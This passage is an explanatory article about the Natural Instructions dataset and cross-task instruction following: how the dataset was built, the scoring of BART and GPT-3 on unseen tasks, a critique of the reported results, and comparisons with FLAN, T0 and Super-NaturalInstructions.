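# Natural Instructions: testing whether language models can do new tasks from written instructions

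## The question and how the dataset was built

Natural Instructions is a dataset of 61 language tasks, each with the instructions researchers had written for the paid workers who produced its data. Swaroop Mishra, Daniel Khashabi, Chitta Baral and Hannaneh Hajishirzi posted a first version in April 2021 and published the work in May 2022 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. They wanted to know whether a language model trained to follow written instructions on some tasks can follow them on a task it was not trained on.

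### The problem in 2020 and 2021

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. In 2020, researchers usually then fine-tuned the model, training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task, such as questions about a paragraph paired with their answers. The resulting model did that task well, but a model fine-tuned to answer questions could not sort the same questions by type without a new set of labelled examples and another round of training.

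Most of those labelled examples came from crowdsourcing. Researchers post small paid jobs on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, along with instructions that describe what to write and what to avoid and usually include a few samples. Ordinary people can do a job that is new to them after reading a page or so of instructions, but the model needs thousands of their answers to learn the same job.

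GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks without fine-tuning if its prompt contained a few worked examples. A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Whether a model could also do a task from a description of it was a separate question.

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of learning by what the model receives. In the ordinary setting, a model *M* learns a single task from instances, each an input *x* with its correct output *y*. It trains on some instances and succeeds if *M*(*x*) = *y* on the others. The input doesn't need to identify the task, because the training data have already fixed it. In the cross-task setting there are many tasks, and each task *t* has an instruction *I*<sub>t</sub> as well as its own instances. The model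 receives the instruction and an input, and should satisfy *M*(*I*<sub>t</sub>, *x*) = *y*. The researchers train the model on instances of some tasks, called seen tasks, and test it on the rest, called unseen tasks. Cross-task generalization means doing well on the unseen tasks.

The instruction matters because one input can have several right outputs, and a model that ignored the instruction could get them all right only by luck. For example, one input consists of the sentence "She chose to make a salad for lunch on Sunday" and the question of how long it took her. If the instruction is to answer the question, the right output is "30 mins". If it is to name the kind of temporal question, the right output is "event duration". If it is to list the words essential for answering, the right output is "making salad", and if it is to report grammatical errors, the right output is "no".

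A task is "unseen" if the model has not trained on its instances. The model may still see solved examples of the task at test time, because an instruction can include a few, as the workers' instructions usually did.

### The Turking Test

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) had already given workers' instructions to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The instructions came from the jobs used to build three well-known datasets. For SNLI, the worker reads a photo caption and writes one sentence that must be true of the photo, one that might be true and one that must be false. For SQuAD, the worker writes questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, and for NewsQA, questions about the highlights of a news story. Efrat and Levy reworded each set of instructions by hand and kept the version on which the model did best. They also replaced on-screen cues, such as a box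 to type in, with written ones, because the model scored zero on all three jobs without the written cues.

Ten annotators then judged the outputs by generous rules. For example, they counted an output as correct if its opening was acceptable, whatever came after. GPT-2 still succeeded on only 0.4% of its attempts at SNLI, 0.2% at SQuAD and 4.2% at NewsQA. Simpler instructions barely helped. When asked to write the *n*th word of a sentence, the model was right 2% of the time, less than the 6.4% it would have scored by always writing "the".

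The errors are more informative than the scores. GPT-2 often continued the text it was given, adding more news highlights or more instructions. The NewsQA instructions forbid "why" questions and most "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one. Efrat and Levy concluded that the model tended to ignore explicit instructions.

That is a fair reading of GPT-2, but the test covered only one model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Efrat and Levy had asked for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and were still waiting when they wrote. They acknowledged that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better. The instructions may also have affected the result, since they were long and written for people looking at a web page. Natural Instructions explored both possibilities by providing many tasks to train on and a common format for the instructions.

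### From workers' instructions to a common form

Khashabi had co-written three of the nine source datasets: Essential-Terms, MultiRC and MC-TACO. He had also led *UnifiedQA* (2020), a single system that handled four formats of question answering and performed about as well as eight models that each specialised in one dataset. *UnifiedQA* argued that the boundaries between formats were artificial. Natural Instructions went further by including other kinds of task alongside question answering. At the time of Natural Instructions, Khashabi was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, following a PhD at the University of Pennsylvania in 2019, according to his speaker biography on Underline, a site for conference recordings. In May 2022 he announced that he would join Johns Hopkins University that fall as an assistant professor. Mishra, who came from Arizona State University,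 did the work as an intern at the institute.

The team began by asking the makers of existing datasets for their crowdsourcing templates, the pages that workers had read. Besides Khashabi's three datasets, the sources were CosmosQA, DROP, QASC, Quoref, ROPES and Winogrande, and a few tasks came from elsewhere. Unlike new instructions, these templates were known to be sufficient for a human reader, because workers had already produced usable data from them. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *NATURAL-INSTRUCTIONS*, the first version of the paper, that the templates also came from many different writers, which gave the collection a natural variety of language.

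Next they split each template, which usually had several steps, into the smallest tasks that still made sense alone. In Quoref's template, workers write questions about a passage and answer them. This became two tasks, writing a question from the passage and answering a given question about the passage. QASC's template, a longer one in which workers chain two science facts into a question, became seven. They split the templates to make task definitions more consistent across datasets and so give the models a better chance of success. Splitting also produced more tasks, which are necessary for studying generalization across tasks. They dropped some steps, including one in QASC where workers query a search engine, which a fixed written instruction cannot reproduce.

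The templates differed in almost every respect. QASC promised workers a bonus of 25 cents for a question that fooled two AI systems. Winogrande put most of its guidance in a common preamble, while MC-TACO relied on examples. To even this out, the team rewrote every instruction into one schema, a fixed set of fields:

- a title, which names the task and the skill it needs;
- a definition, which holds the core of the instruction and ran to about 65 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average;
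- things to avoid, which mark off answers that are out of bounds;
- emphasis and caution, for the warnings that a template had highlighted;
- a prompt, a one-line command that comes just before the input;
- positive examples, which show acceptable answers with a reason for each;
- negative examples, which show unacceptable answers with a reason and, where possible, a suggestion for repair.

To fill in the fields, the team did a good deal of editing on the instructions workers had read. They cut repetition because they thought it helped people but hindered models. Where they could, they also wrote missing examples, reasons and suggestions. QASC's template had no negative examples, and of the six templates they analysed in detail, only Quoref's gave a reason for every example and a suggestion for every negative one. One author made the changes and another verified them. Mishra and colleagues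 acknowledge that mapping the instructions to the fields loses information, such as the layout of boxes on a web page.

The team then extracted instances of each task from the data the workers had produced. The first version of the dataset had about 620,000 instances, and the published version had 193,000. A human check of 240 instances found over 96% of the answers correct. That sample is large enough to rule out widespread errors from the splitting and editing, but too small to confirm the quality of each of the 61 tasks.

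### One task in full

MC-TACO is a test of common sense about time. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, defined five kinds of question: how long an event takes, how often it happens, when it typically happens, in what order events come, and whether a state lasts. Workers read a sentence and wrote a question of one of these kinds, which the sentence itself must not answer. Two other workers checked each question and added a correct and an incorrect answer. In Natural Instructions, writing a question about duration is a task of its own:

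| Field | Content for the event-duration task |
|---|---|
| Title | Writing questions that involve commonsense understanding of "event duration" |
| Definition | Write a question about event duration, based on the given sentence. Event duration means how long events typically last: brushing teeth, for example, takes a few minutes. |
| Emphasis and caution | A question may have more than one correct answer. |
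| Things to avoid | Questions whose answer appears in the text. The reader should have to use "instinct" or "common sense". |
| Positive example | The input is a sentence about Jack, who was very tired after playing basketball when school was over. A good output is "How long did Jack play basketball?", because it concerns the duration of an event. |
| Negative example | The input is "He spent two hours on his homework." A bad output is "How long did he do his homework?", because the sentence already gives the answer. |
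| Prompt | Ask a question on "event duration" based on the provided sentence. |

One instance of this task has the input "Still, Preetam vows to marry Nandini if she meets him again." The expected output is "How long had they known each other?"

The basketball and homework questions have the same form and both concern duration, so a reader who saw only the positive example, about basketball, would have no reason to reject the homework question. They differ in how the question relates to the sentence, which the things-to-avoid field describes and the negative example illustrates.

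The examples also share the opening "How long did". In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for word patterns that recurred in the instruction examples of 14 datasets, including most of the Natural Instructions sources. "How long" occurs in all three duration examples that MC-TACO's workers saw, and in 87.6% of the duration questions they then wrote. In a small experiment, ten graduate students in the field wrote duration questions from the MC-TACO instructions. They used the pattern in 68% of their questions when the examples were included and 38% when they were not, which supports the idea that the examples caused the repetition.

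So the expected outputs in the dataset carry traces of the instructions that produced them. If a model copies the opening of an example, its output will often share words with the reference answer, whether or not the model has used the definition. Parmar and colleagues note that their findings are relevant to training with crowdsourcing instructions, though their own experiments used models fine-tuned on single datasets.

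### Raw instructions against the schema

An appendix to the paper tests whether this editing helped by comparing GPT-3's performance on the original templates and on the schema version, leaving out the negative examples. The comparison covers the first task from each of four datasets. Scores are in ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence the model's answer shares.

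| Source dataset | Raw template | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Quoref | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| MC-TACO | 5.0 | 42.6 |
| CosmosQA | 6.9 | 17.7 |
| QASC | 3.7 | 51.3 |

The gains are large on all four, and the low scores on raw templates agree with what Efrat and Levy had found. We can't easily tell which change produced the gains. The raw templates averaged 2,500 tokens and the schema versions 950. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so an average raw template may not have fit. The schema versions were also worded differently, described a single step instead of a whole sequence, and included explanations the team had added. Mishra and colleagues suggest only that verbosity might be part of the reason, and four comparisons can't support much more than that.

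In a follow-up study, *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, the same four researchers and Yejin Choi (Mishra, Khashabi et al., 2021) rewrote the instructions for 12 of the Natural Instructions tasks by hand for a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. One CosmosQA instruction had asked for common-sense questions that were long, interesting and complex. The rewritten version listed phrases to use, such as "what may happen" and "why might". Other rewrites broke a task into steps or turned prohibitions into positive commands. With five examples in the prompt, the average score rose from 44 to 58. The rewritten instructions were usually shorter, but the tasks whose instructions were shortened most did not consistently improve most.

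Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the appendix result. The same finding also makes scores on the dataset harder to interpret, because the team had already cleaned up the instructions that gained 14 points when rewritten. A low score on a Natural Instructions task may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that this wording does not suit it. The later paper attributes the gap between raw and rewritten instructions to wording, and its authors spent roughly 15 minutes per task on each type of rewrite.

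### What the 61 tasks cover

The Allen Institute for AI states a broad aim on the project's website: a model that understands instructions should be able to solve any unseen task, given instructions for it. The dataset covers only a narrow range of those tasks. It is in English and contains only text, because the team passed over datasets with visual or auditory steps. In the first version, 16 of the 61 tasks ask the model to answer questions, 13 to write questions and 12 to classify something. Eight ask for wrong answers, like those in a multiple-choice test, and seven for a small change to a given text. Three ask for longer texts, and two are verification tasks, such as finding the words that two sentences share. The published version sorts the tasks into six categories instead of seven.

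The tasks are less varied than you might expect from these labels, because nearly all the source datasets are question-answering datasets. A classification task usually means classifying a question, and a text-modification task may mean changing one word so that the answer flips. The categories do not include translation or summarization, which are both common tasks in the field.

MC-TACO supplies 19 of the 61 tasks. Fifteen of them come from its five kinds of question, each of which has one task for writing questions, one for answering them and one for writing wrong answers. The other four are classification tasks. Many of the 15 are near copies of one another with "frequency" in place of "duration", so an "unseen" test task can closely resemble a training task. In the 2021 version, the training tasks include writing wrong answers to questions about how long an event lasts, and the test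 tasks include writing wrong answers to questions about how often it happens. A model can do well on the second with little more than what it learned from the first.

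## Testing models on tasks they were not trained on

Many of the 61 tasks are near copies of one another, so a score on "unseen" tasks depends heavily on which tasks the researchers hold back. Mishra and colleagues tried four ways of dividing the dataset, and the results differed a great deal.

### The procedure

They began by choosing a split, the division into seen and unseen tasks. The main split is random. It makes two tasks from each of the six categories unseen, 12 in all, and leaves 49 for training. Tasks whose answers a program can't score reliably could not be among the 12. The other three splits hold back something specific:

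- a category: the model trains on no question-writing tasks, then has to write questions;
- a dataset: the model trains on nothing taken from QASC, then does the QASC tasks;
- a task: the model trains on the other 60 tasks, then writes questions for QASC.

The researchers also varied the encoding, which determines which instruction fields go before the input. The model receives plain text with a label before each part, such as "definition:", and writes its answer after the final label, "output:". The shortest encoding contains only the input. Others add the prompt, the definition or the examples, and the fullest has every field and as many examples as fit. The researchers trained and tested each model with the same encoding, so the model given only the input never saw any instructions.

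They then fine-tuned BART-base on the seen tasks and scored its answers on the unseen ones. BART-base has 140 million parameters, which was small even then, and processes the whole input before generating any output. For comparison, they gave the full instructions to GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger. They could not fine-tune GPT-3, so its only guidance on the tasks was the instructions, including their examples.

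### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of measures for judging computer-written summaries. ROUGE-L is the one based on the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that appear in both the answer and the reference in the same order, with or without other words in between. Suppose the reference has *m* words, the answer has *n*, and the common subsequence has *L*. Precision is then *P* = *L*/*n* and recall is *R* = *L*/*m*. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026), which applies the measure to summaries of health conversations, gives the general formula:

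ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)*PR* / (*R* + β²*P*)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. If they count equally, the formula reduces to 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), which researchers usually multiply by 100.

In the event-duration instance about Preetam and Nandini, the reference is "How long had they known each other?" Here are three possible answers:

| Answer | Words shared in order | Score |
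|---|---|---|
| How long did they know each other? | how, long, they, each, other | 71 |
| How long did Jack play basketball? | how, long | 31 |
| For how many months were they engaged? | how, they | 29 |

The last answer is a question about duration, as the instruction requires, and concerns the right people. The second answer copies the instruction's positive example word for word and has nothing to do with Preetam. It still scores slightly higher than the last answer because it uses the usual opening.

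The score is more dependable for classification tasks because they have few possible answers. A correct one-word label scores 100 if the model stops there, but only 18 if the model adds nine more words.

Tasks that ask for a small change to a text have the opposite problem. One Winogrande task gives the sentence "PersonX learned new organizational skills from PersonY because _ 's day schedule was very chaotic." The model should change a word so that the blank refers to the other person, and the reference answer replaces "chaotic" with "efficient". A model that returned the sentence unchanged would score over 90 even though it had completely failed the task.

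### Results on the four splits

| Held back | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: 12 tasks | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| Category: writing questions | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| Dataset: QASC | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Task: writing QASC questions | 20 | 56 | 33 |

BART does better with instructions on every split. The abstract of the published paper gives the gain as "19%", but this is a gain of 19 ROUGE-L points, from 13 to 32 on the random split. The relative gain is 146%. A model that receives no instructions may not be a fair baseline.

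The hardest test leaves a whole category of tasks out of training, and it gives the weakest result. BART scores 17 on question writing if it has never trained on a question-writing task, and 56 on QASC questions if it has trained on the other question-writing tasks. GPT-3 scores 33 on both test sets, so they are probably about equally difficult, and most of the 39-point gap probably comes from BART's training. BART also scores low when answer generation is the category left out, reaching 19 with full instructions. Instructions seem to help BART mainly when it has already trained on the same kind of task.

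BART's surprisingly high score of 37 on QASC without any instructions may partly reflect copying. Several QASC tasks, such as combining two facts into one, have outputs made largely of words from the input, so a model can earn points by repeating them. The 14-point gain with instructions is a better measure of how much the instructions help than either score alone.

### Is the comparison with GPT-3 fair?

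BART beats GPT-3 on three of the four splits despite being much smaller, a result the paper stresses. On the held-out category, however, GPT-3 scores almost twice as high as BART. BART's lead on the random split also depends on the negative examples. When the researchers removed them from the full instructions, GPT-3 rose from 24 to 44 and BART from 32 to 35, which put GPT-3 nine points ahead. BART gained no more than three points from this change on any split.

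GPT-3 had learned from ordinary text to continue patterns, and a negative example includes a bad answer after the word "output" as part of the pattern. Mishra and colleagues offer a similar explanation in the first version of the paper, which is that GPT-3 can easily mimic positive examples but needs deeper understanding to use negative ones.

That version contains a smaller experiment on three tasks: answering Winogrande questions, writing QASC questions and classifying MC-TACO questions. GPT-3 averaged 18 with full instructions, 23 without the negative examples and 13 without the positive ones. With the prompt alone, it scored 13. A definition added about three points and positive examples added about eight. Removing the negative examples raised the MC-TACO score from 10 to 21 but lowered the Winogrande score from 14 to 12.

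The researchers also limited GPT-3 to 16 tokens of output, the default setting, or about 12 words. The Winogrande modification task requires between 15 and 30 words, so GPT-3 could not finish a correct answer. A perfect 20-word answer cut off after 12 words would score 75. For tasks with short answers, the limit probably helped by cutting off some of the unwanted text GPT-3 tended to add. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

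The published paper lists GPT-3 as "not fine-tuned" but gives the engine as "davinci-instruct". According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company deployed an early version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in January 2021. The accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), says OpenAI trained that version on demonstrations, sample answers that show the desired behaviour. Judging by the name and date, "davinci-instruct" was very likely a model of this kind. If so, "not fine-tuned" is accurate only in the sense that GPT-3 had not trained on Natural Instructions.

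The tuning may not have mattered much with the full instructions. The 2021 version used the plain "davinci" engine and also reported an average of 24, although on a different set of tasks.

### Which parts of the instructions help

To see what each field contributes, the researchers trained BART with different encodings on the random split. Rows below that start with a plus sign also include the prompt.

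| Encoding | Classify | Write questions | Answer questions | Modify text | Verify | Write wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0 | 26 | 6 | 33 | 7 | 21 | 13 |
| Prompt | 7 | 27 | 22 | 34 | 9 | 22 | 20 |
| + definition | 50 | 35 | 24 | 36 | 7 | 25 | 30 |
| + things to avoid | 4 | 33 | 24 | 58 | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| + emphasis and caution | 16 | 38 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 26 | 26 |
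| + positive examples | 14 | 53 | 22 | 17 | 7 | 25 | 23 |
| + definition and positive examples | 56 | 51 | 23 | 37 | 6 | 25 | 33 |
| Full instructions | 52 | 46 | 25 | 35 | 7 | 25 | 32 |

Different fields help different categories. The definition raises the classification score from 7 to 50, probably because it explains what the labels are and when each applies. For example, the definition for one DROP task lists three types of answer (span, number and date) and describes how to recognise each. Positive examples raise the score for writing questions from 27 to 53. Some of that gain may come from better questions and some from shared openings such as "How long did".

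For answering questions, the one-line prompt accounts for almost all of the gain. The things-to-avoid field helps most with modifying text, where it raises the score from 34 to 58. In the Winogrande task above, this field forbids changing more than a word or two. A model may keep most of the input because it is obeying this rule or because it has merely learned to copy, and the score doesn't show which.

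Instructions barely improve BART's score on verification tasks. It scores 7 without them, and no encoding adds more than two points. This may be because of the random split, which holds back two tasks from every category. The dataset has only two verification tasks, so BART trained on none, and its verification score is in effect a small test on a held-out category.

Each average covers only 12 tasks, so small differences between averages mean little. The difference between 33 and 32, for example, does not show that the remaining fields hurt performance. The large shifts within a category are more informative, but each category has only two test tasks, so one unusual task can change its score a lot.

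The paper's version of this table has two errors. One is in the gains printed in brackets beside the averages. The caption describes them as absolute gains over the model without instructions, but the definition row shows a gain of 50 when its average is only 17 points above the first row. BART's bracketed numbers are percentage gains over the prompt-only row (30 is 50% more than 20). GPT-3's bracketed 11 is an absolute gain, the difference between its 24 and BART's 13. The 2021 version reported gains as percentages, so the BART figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

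The other error affects the main result. The six category scores in the no-instructions row average 15.5, but the paper gives their average as 13. Every other row's printed average matches its category scores after rounding, and each category has the same number of test tasks, so weighting can't explain the gap. Either the 13 or one of the category scores is wrong. If the category scores are right, instructions added about 16 points instead of 19, which still supports the conclusion that they helped.

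### Training on more tasks

In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of tasks they trained BART on. They drew training sets of different sizes at random, tested BART on six unseen tasks, one from each category, and averaged the results over five draws. BART's score rose with more training tasks when it was given instructions, but without instructions, extra tasks made no clear difference.

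This pattern rules out the explanation that BART only needed more practice in producing short English answers to achieve the main result. If that were true, the extra tasks should have helped the model without instructions as well. The pattern also gave researchers a reason to collect hundreds of tasks, as later projects did.

### The errors and the ceiling

In the first version of the paper, Mishra and colleagues sorted GPT-3's and BART's mistakes on three tasks by hand. GPT-3 added redundant text to every sampled answer on two of the tasks and to 87% of its QASC questions, while BART never did. When asked to write a wrong answer to a question about duration, GPT-3 copied an answer from the instructions 20% of the time and gave a correct answer 23% of the time.

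BART kept to the expected form but often got the content wrong. It wrote a vague or invalid question for QASC 45% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-3. These percentages come from small samples. The paper gives 30 per task, but several of BART's percentages, such as 45% and 5%, are impossible with 30 samples and fit 20.

These errors affect the scores unequally. ROUGE-L penalizes GPT-3's extra words even when the answer before them is right, and gives BART some credit for a well-formed question that makes no sense. Fine-tuning taught BART when to stop, which may explain part of its lead with full instructions.

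To estimate how high a score could go, the researchers also trained a separate BART model on each test task, using labelled instances and no instructions. These models averaged 66, while BART with full instructions reached 32 on the random split. The average of 66 is a practical ceiling for a model of this size, and a stronger model could exceed it.

The scores of models trained on the test task itself also vary by category. In the first version, these models averaged 63, with 83 on verification and 80 on classification but only 29 on writing wrong answers. A question has countless wrong answers and the reference lists few of them, so even a well-trained model scores low. BART's 25 in that category is probably close to the highest score this measure would allow. Most of the room for improvement was in answering questions, verification and modifying text.

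### What the 2021 version adds

The April 2021 version split the tasks differently, with 26 for training and 35 for testing. The researchers chose test tasks that could be scored reliably by automatic methods, and kept at least one task from every category for training. BART's average score rose from 17 without instructions to 28 with the full instructions. With only the prompt and definition, it was 27.

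So the gain does not depend on one particular choice of 12 test tasks, and the larger test set makes the average steadier. The gain was smaller here, at 11 points, which fits the finding that BART benefits from more training tasks, although the test tasks also differed. The definition again helped classification most, raising its score from 8 with the prompt alone to 28. Verification, which had a task in training this time, rose from 16 to 33 with full instructions. This is not an independent replication, though, because the same team used the same model and collection of tasks.

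BART also improved on BLEURT, a neural network that rates how well an answer matches a reference (higher is better). Its score rose from −1.13 to −0.76, so the gain was not just an effect of the way ROUGE-L counts words. GPT-3's gain looks weaker on this measure. Giving GPT-3 positive examples instead of the prompt raised its ROUGE-L from 14 to 24 but left its BLEURT score at −1.37. The examples may have led GPT-3 to use the expected words without making its answers much better.

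The same version compares instructions with a small amount of labelled data. The researchers fine-tuned BART-base on ten instances of each test task, without the 26 training tasks. It averaged between 36 and 38, depending on the encoding, which was eight to ten points higher than it scored with full instructions and training on the 26 tasks. Training on both the 26 tasks and the ten instances of each test task gave averages between 44 and 46, and the prompt alone then did as well as the full instructions.

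## How FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions ran the same test

Within six months of the first version of Natural Instructions, two larger projects also trained models on many tasks described in writing and tested them on others. Google Research posted FLAN in September 2021, and BigScience, an open research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, posted T0 in October. Super-NaturalInstructions, a much bigger successor whose authors included all four from Natural Instructions, followed in April 2022.

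### Was Natural Instructions first?

Mishra and colleagues write in the published paper that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to show that instructions improve cross-task generalization. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an instruction and as a task.

Five months earlier, in *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020), Weller, Lourie and colleagues had trained models on some task descriptions and tested them on others. Their dataset, ZEST, phrases each task as a question about US presidents, dog breeds or national parks, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" Crowdworkers answered each question for about twenty passages. The models were trained on 538 questions and tested on 599 new ones. The best model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, succeeded on 12% of the new tasks, while a person would succeed on an estimated 42%. This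 measure is strict because a task counted only if the model scored at least 90 out of 100 across all its passages. Averaged over individual answers, the model scored 56.

Weller and colleagues also ran the model without the question. Its average on the development tasks fell from 56 to 1 because it answered "NA" (not answerable) every time. This compared performance on unseen tasks with and without instructions, so in a sense the result already existed in 2020. We learn little from the drop, though, because a passage about a park has no right answer until someone asks a question. ZEST is also limited to tasks that involve answering questions about a passage. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* used the same dataset and setting in January 2021.

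Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) covered a wider range of tasks in *Meta-tuning Language Models to Answer Prompts Better*, which appeared in the same month as Natural Instructions. They turned 43 classification datasets into yes-or-no questions such as "Is the review positive?" and trained the 770-million-parameter version of UnifiedQA on them. To keep test tasks unseen, they tagged each dataset by its properties and never trained on one with the same tags as the test dataset. A model tested on film reviews, for example, could not have trained on hotel reviews. The extra training raised accuracy on an older test of topic classification from 46% to 59%. The model received the question both before and after this training, so the result shows that practice on many described tasks helps with new ones, but not how much the description contributes.

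The claim to be first is therefore too broad. These papers are consistent with a narrower claim, that Natural Instructions was the first to train one copy of a model with detailed instructions for several types of task and another copy without them, and measure the difference.

The FLAN and T0 papers both mention the preprint and point to the solved examples in its full instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), the FLAN paper, calls the result promising and compares it to FLAN's own few-shot experiment, which also puts solved examples in the input. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), the T0 paper, describes the 61 tasks as narrowly defined and says that it focuses on zero-shot performance, with no examples in the input. In the 2021 version of the preprint, however,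 BART gained almost as much from the prompt and definition alone as from the full instructions.

### How the designs differ

| | Natural Instructions | FLAN | T0 | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instructions | Dataset makers, for crowdworkers; the team edited them | The researchers, for the model | 36 contributors, for the model | 88 contributors, who reused crowdworkers' instructions where they could |
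| Average length in words | 134 | 8 | 25 | 57 |
| Solved examples in the input | Yes, in the full instructions | None in the main test | None | Two by default |
| What the main test holds back | 12 tasks chosen at random | One cluster of similar datasets at a time | Four types of task at once | 12 categories of task |
| Main model | BART-base, 140 million parameters | Google model, 137 billion | T5, 11 billion | T5, 11 billion |
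| Scoring | ROUGE-L on free text | Ranking of options for classification, free text otherwise | Ranking of options | ROUGE-L on free text |

The lengths come from a comparison in the Super-NaturalInstructions paper. Its figure of 134 for Natural Instructions probably covers the definition, things-to-avoid, and emphasis-and-caution fields, since it is close to their combined length and about twice the average length of the definition alone.

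In an appendix, Mishra and colleagues compare their instructions with the shorter ones from T0's collection by testing GPT-3 with each on two question-answering tasks. On Quoref, the version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions scored 47 with the longer instructions and 43 with the shorter ones, and plain GPT-3 scored 13 and 2. On DROP, the tuned version scored 10 and 6, and the plain one scored 3 and 2. Scores were higher with the longer instructions in all four comparisons, but two tasks are too few to show whether length helps in general.

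The word "task" also means something different in each design. In Natural Instructions a task is one step in making a dataset, in FLAN it is a dataset, and in T0 it is a general ability that several datasets test. FLAN's 62 datasets and the 61 tasks of Natural Instructions therefore differ in breadth. FLAN and T0 both hold back every dataset of a given type, so their main tests are more like the hardest split in Natural Instructions, where a whole category was missing from training. Both teams acknowledge that grouping datasets by type is partly a matter of judgement.

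Scoring matters just as much. With option ranking, the researchers list the possible answers, compute the probability the model assigns to each, and take the most probable as its choice. The model can't lose points by adding extra words or using the wrong word for the right label. With free text, it has to write the answer itself, and ROUGE-L penalizes any extra words, so a model that ranks the options well may still score badly.

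### FLAN and T0 against GPT-3

Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, short instructions with slots for the input. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a negative film review instead of asking whether a review was negative. They called training on this mixture "instruction tuning". To test each cluster, they trained a separate model on the other clusters, excluding closely related ones. When testing natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), they also excluded paraphrase datasets.

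FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 19 of 25 tests, or 20 in another version of the paper. Six of the 25 are translation tests, with each direction between English and another language counted separately. The count of 19 depends on using the template that scored best on separate development data for each test. When scores are averaged over templates instead, FLAN is ahead on 17 tests, according to the paper's tables.

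GPT-3 and FLAN had different pre-training, so the better comparison is between FLAN and the same model before instruction tuning. The tuned model's average is higher on all but five of the 25 tests. Some gains are very large, such as the rise in accuracy from 42% to 77% on OpenBookQA, a science quiz. But accuracy fell from 88% to 68% on ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a news summary. Wei and colleagues observe that the gains are small or absent where the task is to finish a sentence. A language model already does that in pre-training, so an instruction adds little.

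For T0, 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote prompts for public datasets. Their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper appeared. The guidelines required only that a fluent English speaker new to the task could understand the prompt, and they encouraged variety. One prompt is written in the voice of a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two questions.

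Webson and colleagues trained a single model, T0, on 39 of the datasets and held back four types of task: natural language inference, sentence completion, and working out what a pronoun refers to or which sense of a word a sentence uses. They held back inference partly because most people can do it without training for it. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-back datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

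The comparison may even have favoured GPT-3. T0's scores are medians over all prompts, while GPT-3's published scores use a single prompt per dataset. When the T0 researchers ran GPT-3 on one inference dataset with ten prompts, the published prompt gave 59% accuracy and the other nine had a median of 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. T0 lost to GPT-3 only on Winogrande and HellaSwag, which both involve completing a text. Removing the instruction from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's median from 34% to 58%, which fits FLAN's explanation, but the same change made little difference on Winogrande.

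### Do small models benefit?

Wei and colleagues repeated the training on smaller models and found that it made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. They suggested that learning the training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a larger model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. Small models do not always get worse, however, since even a version of T0 with 3 billion parameters improved.

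Webson and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. One is the type of model. FLAN is a decoder-only model, which learns purely by predicting the next word. T5 has a separate part for reading the input, and its pre-training consisted mainly of filling in missing stretches of text, which earlier studies had found more effective. The other is that T0's prompts varied more in length and style. They note in support that extra prompts for each dataset improved T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN.

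The FLAN and T0 teams compared a model before and after training on many tasks. For Natural Instructions, Mishra and colleagues instead compared two copies of BART that had both trained on the seen tasks, one with instructions and one without. Their result shows that a model with 140 million parameters can use instructions. Wei and colleagues cite it as evidence that the approach can work at a smaller scale, but it doesn't establish that the gain extends to a model that small, because it doesn't show that training made BART better at unseen tasks than it was before.

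Later work by Google largely resolved the question. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung, Hou and colleagues trained T5 models of 80 million to 11 billion parameters on 1,836 tasks. The resulting models, called Flan-T5, improved at every size, as did an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, another Google model. PaLM is decoder-only, like FLAN, so the type of model can't fully explain the harm in the earlier experiment. The much larger set of tasks is a more likely reason for the change, but Chung and colleagues also added worked examples and step-by-step reasoning to the training data, so their main result doesn't isolate one cause.

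### Super-NaturalInstructions

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), by Wang, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, expanded the original 61 tasks to 1,616. The tasks cover 76 types and 55 languages, and 576 are not in English. Most of the new tasks came from a public call for contributions. The 88 contributors included Arizona State University students taking part as a class project. Contributors drew on existing datasets, the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing jobs, and simple puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

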